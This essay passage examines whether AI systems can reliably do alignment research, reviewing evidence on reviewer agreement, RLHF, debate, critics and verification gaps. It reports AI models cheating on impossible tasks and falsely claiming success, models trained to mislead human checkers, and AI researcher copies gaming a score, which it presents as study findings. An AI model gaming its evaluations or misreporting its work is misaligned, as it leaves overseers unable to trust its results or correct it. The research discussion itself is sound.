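Their first premise is that such an assessment depends on fuzzy tasks. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success and answers that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks have no clear test and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define a bus exactly. In the harder cases, people make systematic errors. Researchers can usually measure whether they have made an AI more capable, but they can't safely measure alignment by giving a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm. They therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can learn from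 the results about the AI that people want to deploy.

The second premise is that AI researchers' errors will be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. AIs also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't expect from a colleague. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. And AIs produce so much research that reviewers may rush. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Those figures suggest that the models will sometimes fake success, but they aren't evidence that the models' errors are undetectable, because anyone who knows a task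 is impossible knows that a report of success is false.

The third premise, about combining evidence, applies even if every individual result is correct. Suppose researchers start out thinking an AI is equally likely to be scheming or not. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and in effect repeat one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. AIs that do research and share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are likely to share assumptions too. If people asked an AI to pick out a few key papers, they would have to trust its choice.

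Finally, people can't rely on later experience to correct these errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, and they gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Being wrong for decades did little harm. With a powerful AI, the first clear sign of a mistaken assessment might come after people have deployed it.

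The last of these premises is probably the weakest. A reader of Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, survive and learn from their mistakes. Carlsmith adds that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and that researchers have better conditions than biologists do because they can read and change anything inside a model and repeat experiments quickly. He also points out that rocket engineers and nuclear safety experts apply what they have learned to cases where they can't risk learning from failure.

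These are good reasons to expect progress on today's systems. But developers learn from a failure only if they notice it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misaligned AIs are often easy to catch now because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. The researchers expect people to make mistakes when judging questions such as whether the lessons carry over to AIs that do neither.

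### Proposed remedies for fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train AIs to do these tasks well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill transfers. For example, an AI might learn to design better honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training will be no better than the tests. People also couldn't tell whether the skill had transferred, because they can't judge the new designs.

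The other remedy is to use scalable oversight to break a hard question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Breaking up the question helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research. The answers to the parts are also correlated probabilities, and no existing method combines these satisfactorily.

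For further research, they suggest having an AI condense a large body of work into a few new results that people have time to check. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and the better it did, the higher the condensed version would score. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. But this wouldn't catch errors in the original research, because a faithful summary of a wrong conclusion would score well. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would directly measure how well people with AI help can find errors, at least the kinds someone thought to plant.

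Leike mostly works around fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he admitted that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on the hard ones, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. But he thought automated research could go ahead without solving them. Several areas of alignment research already have numerical measures of progress. In others, people could write a scoring guide, let the AI optimise for it, and fix the guide whenever the AI found a way to cheat. The AI could also try many ideas without having good taste, and people would then keep the best findings and have the AI replicate them many times.

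Replication protects against accidents, but if the same model repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same misleading result. Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, raised this problem of correlated errors in the comments on Leike's post. Leike agreed that it was a worry, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He also thought most of the small judgement calls in research don't matter much. Pfau replied that AIs would read and produce so much research that they would develop an intuition they couldn't explain for which research is promising. People would then have to follow it without understanding it or give up much of the speed they wanted from automation.

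### Whether people could recognise a good idea at all

In the 2022 thread, Leike argued against people who distrust AI research but hope that human researchers will solve alignment. If alignment proposals aren't easier to evaluate than to generate, he wrote, human research is in trouble too, because whoever finds a good proposal will struggle to convince anyone else to use it. In 2024, he called what good alignment research is a really difficult question, but still held that evaluation is easier than generation "in particular for alignment research".

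The argument does show that human researchers need some way to recognise good work, but they may get by with a weaker one than people would need for an AI's work. One commenter replied that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes but is unlikely to have been selected for looking safe while being unsafe. Readers therefore rely on the author's good intentions as well as their own checking. Another commenter thought Leike had the danger backwards, because people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. Even if people learned to keep looking for flaws, they would need some way to decide when to stop looking and turn the system on.

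In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike now argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, so can an AI researcher of human ability. He expects people to be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field. This makes its work much easier to check than a superintelligence's. But the AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, and a thousand copies of one model won't disagree with each other as a thousand people would. Leike also requires that people trust the AI to do the research well more than they trust themselves, so they would need good evidence about the AI before relying on its work.

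Employers face a milder version of this problem. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah compares using AI for alignment research at Google DeepMind to hiring people more competent than himself. One risk he lists is hiring someone whose work looks good only because he is bad at evaluating it. He accepts that such risks are more severe with AI but thinks people can manage them. However, an employer can ask a candidate's former colleagues whether the candidate's work held up over the years, while a newly trained AI has no such record.

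## What tests of human and AI checkers have found

### Conference reviewers

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says that NeurIPS reviewers agree far more often than chance. He reports that two committees reading the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, and he gives an agreement rate of 94% for papers good enough for a talk or a "spotlight".

The 77% matches the agreement rate in a 2021 experiment by the conference's organisers, reported in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They sent 882 submissions to two committees each, without telling the committees. The two disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. But they accepted only 22.7% of the papers on average, so even committees choosing at random at that rate would often agree, mostly by both rejecting a paper. They would both accept about 5% of the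 papers (0.227 × 0.227) and both reject about 60% (0.773 × 0.773), which makes 65% agreement. The actual 77% was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On average, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 94% agreement is even weaker evidence. The two sides picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights and had only 3 in common. They agreed on about 94% of the 882 papers because neither side picked most of the others, and random picks would have produced almost the same figure. This is a problem for Leike's plan, which needs people to find a few excellent ideas among a very large number. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that decisions would be more arbitrary at a much more selective conference.

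Some of the disagreement was harmless. When the organisers surveyed the senior reviewers responsible for disputed papers, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Nobody knows how many such errors both committees missed, because committees that reached the same verdict may have had the same tastes or blind spots.

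### People checking AI answers

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people caught about 50% more flaws in the work they were checking when they were given AI-written critiques of it. Leike called the result surprisingly strong, though he noted that the task wasn't hard for people and that the raters may not have been very careful.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how training a model on approval affects people's ability to check its work. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each of its programs. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For incorrect programs,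 it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model often wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the students tried, and its code was harder to read.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the training, which they describe in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, wasn't given the passages, so its scores could reflect how plausible an answer sounded but not whether the passage supported it. When the researchers supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't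 repeat the tests on people.

The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when the scorer can't tell correct work from incorrect work, as people couldn't if they had to rate work they didn't understand.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people add anything to an AI that is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

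People in the second experiment had more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, 75% of which were again right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes before answering it. The half who also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer as they researched, even when it was wrong. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took every claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

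Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known positive result from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. In the reanalysis, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

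These experiments used old models and two-option questions, and experts thought only about 40% of the AI-written suggestions were likely to help. AI assistance worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking whether court filings met a list of legal requirements. People with the assistant were generally more accurate than people working alone. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Being able to look for the evidence in the filing itself may have helped them.

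### Debates and critics

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, some people read AI-written arguments for both answers before they started chatting. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. Debate builds on this idea of presenting arguments for both answers, and a much newer experiment tested it on people.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main debate experiment, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and accuracy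 went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. Debate clearly helped, but the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it.

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether people knew when they were right. Among those who had read debates, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, which gives some support to Leike's rule that people should discard whatever they can't evaluate. But following the rule here would mean discarding most of the work and still being wrong about a quarter of the rest.

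AI judges gained less from debate. When the researchers gave them no prior beliefs about the topic, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, did not significantly change the accuracy of four other commercial models, and lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of seven AI judges, told some to hold true beliefs and others false ones, and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong answer in 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong answer in 27.8%. Discussion therefore tended to spread errors among copies and correct them among different models.

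Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One debater proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of the five pairings, the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate and cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

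Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a judge learns little from a critic that knows no more than the judge does. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The theory of debate relies on long exchanges that narrow a dispute to one small point, so this experiment is mainly evidence for critiques rather than for debate.

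None of the debaters in these tests had been trained to win over the judge, and such training puts much more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems using scores from a weaker AI judge, and used an answer key only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell. When they added a critic trained to win the judge over, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the answer key itself.

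The critic also needed restrictions. In early runs, it learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed the problem but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers impose some restriction like this. Developers can use an answer key to check whether a restriction works, but they won't have one for the tasks where they most need debate.

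### Models that check better than they answer

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France but name the wrong city when asked for the capital. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge from computational gaps, as in P versus NP, and from aesthetic gaps, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it.

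To compare how well models recognise and produce facts, researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it. With more training, they usually became good at both. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers sooner than the ability to recognise them.

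The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they accepted both the old and the new one as correct, so in this test they were more reliable at answering than at checking.

Results on reasoning tasks vary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that language models learned to check Hamiltonian cycles accurately without being able to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route can be very hard to find but is easy to check.

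The gap was much smaller in *Mind the Gap* (2024), which measured how much models improved on grade-school maths problems when they filtered their answers using their own judgement. A 14-billion-parameter model got 64% of the problems right unaided. Filtering changed its accuracy by between −5.6 and +3.2 percentage points, depending on the checking method. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gained almost nothing from any method. Recchia and colleagues also cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve.

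These measurements compare a model with itself. They matter for self-improvement, in which a model learns from whichever of its own answers it judges to be good, but they are weaker evidence about overseeing a more capable AI.

Most of these experiments also measure only whether the checker reached the right verdict. A checker can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, and may then accept the next bad one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most with expert notes on the specific errors. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a checker found the real mistake.

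### Research with a score, and proofs with a checker

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a direct test of AI doing alignment research. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which stood in for people training AI systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovered. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

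Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000.

Some of the copies tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. When the task was to predict whether code was correct, a copy ran the code against some tests and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified both.

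The legitimate methods did less well elsewhere. On new datasets, the best one scored 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for coding, while the second best scored 0.75 for maths and made coding worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. It had tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this doesn't rule out a benefit. But the copies had tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given, and the score didn't measure whether a method would work anywhere else. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, which it said most alignment problems lack. It suggested that evaluating results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

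Mathematics has a much stronger check. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, as with VP ≠ VNP, a computer can check the proof even if it is very long or no one can follow it.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. They write "differ by at most two" and forget to require that the primes in each pair be different. Every prime paired with itself now counts, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the original question. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the whole proof.

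Anthropic's score also had to be checked against the question it was meant to answer. It measured success on particular models and datasets, but people wanted to know whether weak supervisors can train stronger systems in general. A mathematician can settle whether a formal statement is the right one by reading it carefully, but Anthropic had to run more experiments to find out how well its result generalized.

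In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Ideally, people agree on what counts as a good solution, and a check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, closely tracks their real quality and can rank them. Training makes small adjustments to a model based on its attempts, so faster checks allow more adjustments and more accurate checks make each one more useful. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing thorough tests for a program. But Wei accepts that some ideas take far longer to check than to propose, such as the idea that eating only bison and broccoli is good for people, which would take years to test.

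Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check, so there are few to compare against. The explanation in terms of training is more convincing. It implies that, in automated alignment research, AI systems should improve fastest at the parts of the work that have a score or a proof checker, and more slowly at judging what the results mean, which is where people most need their help.
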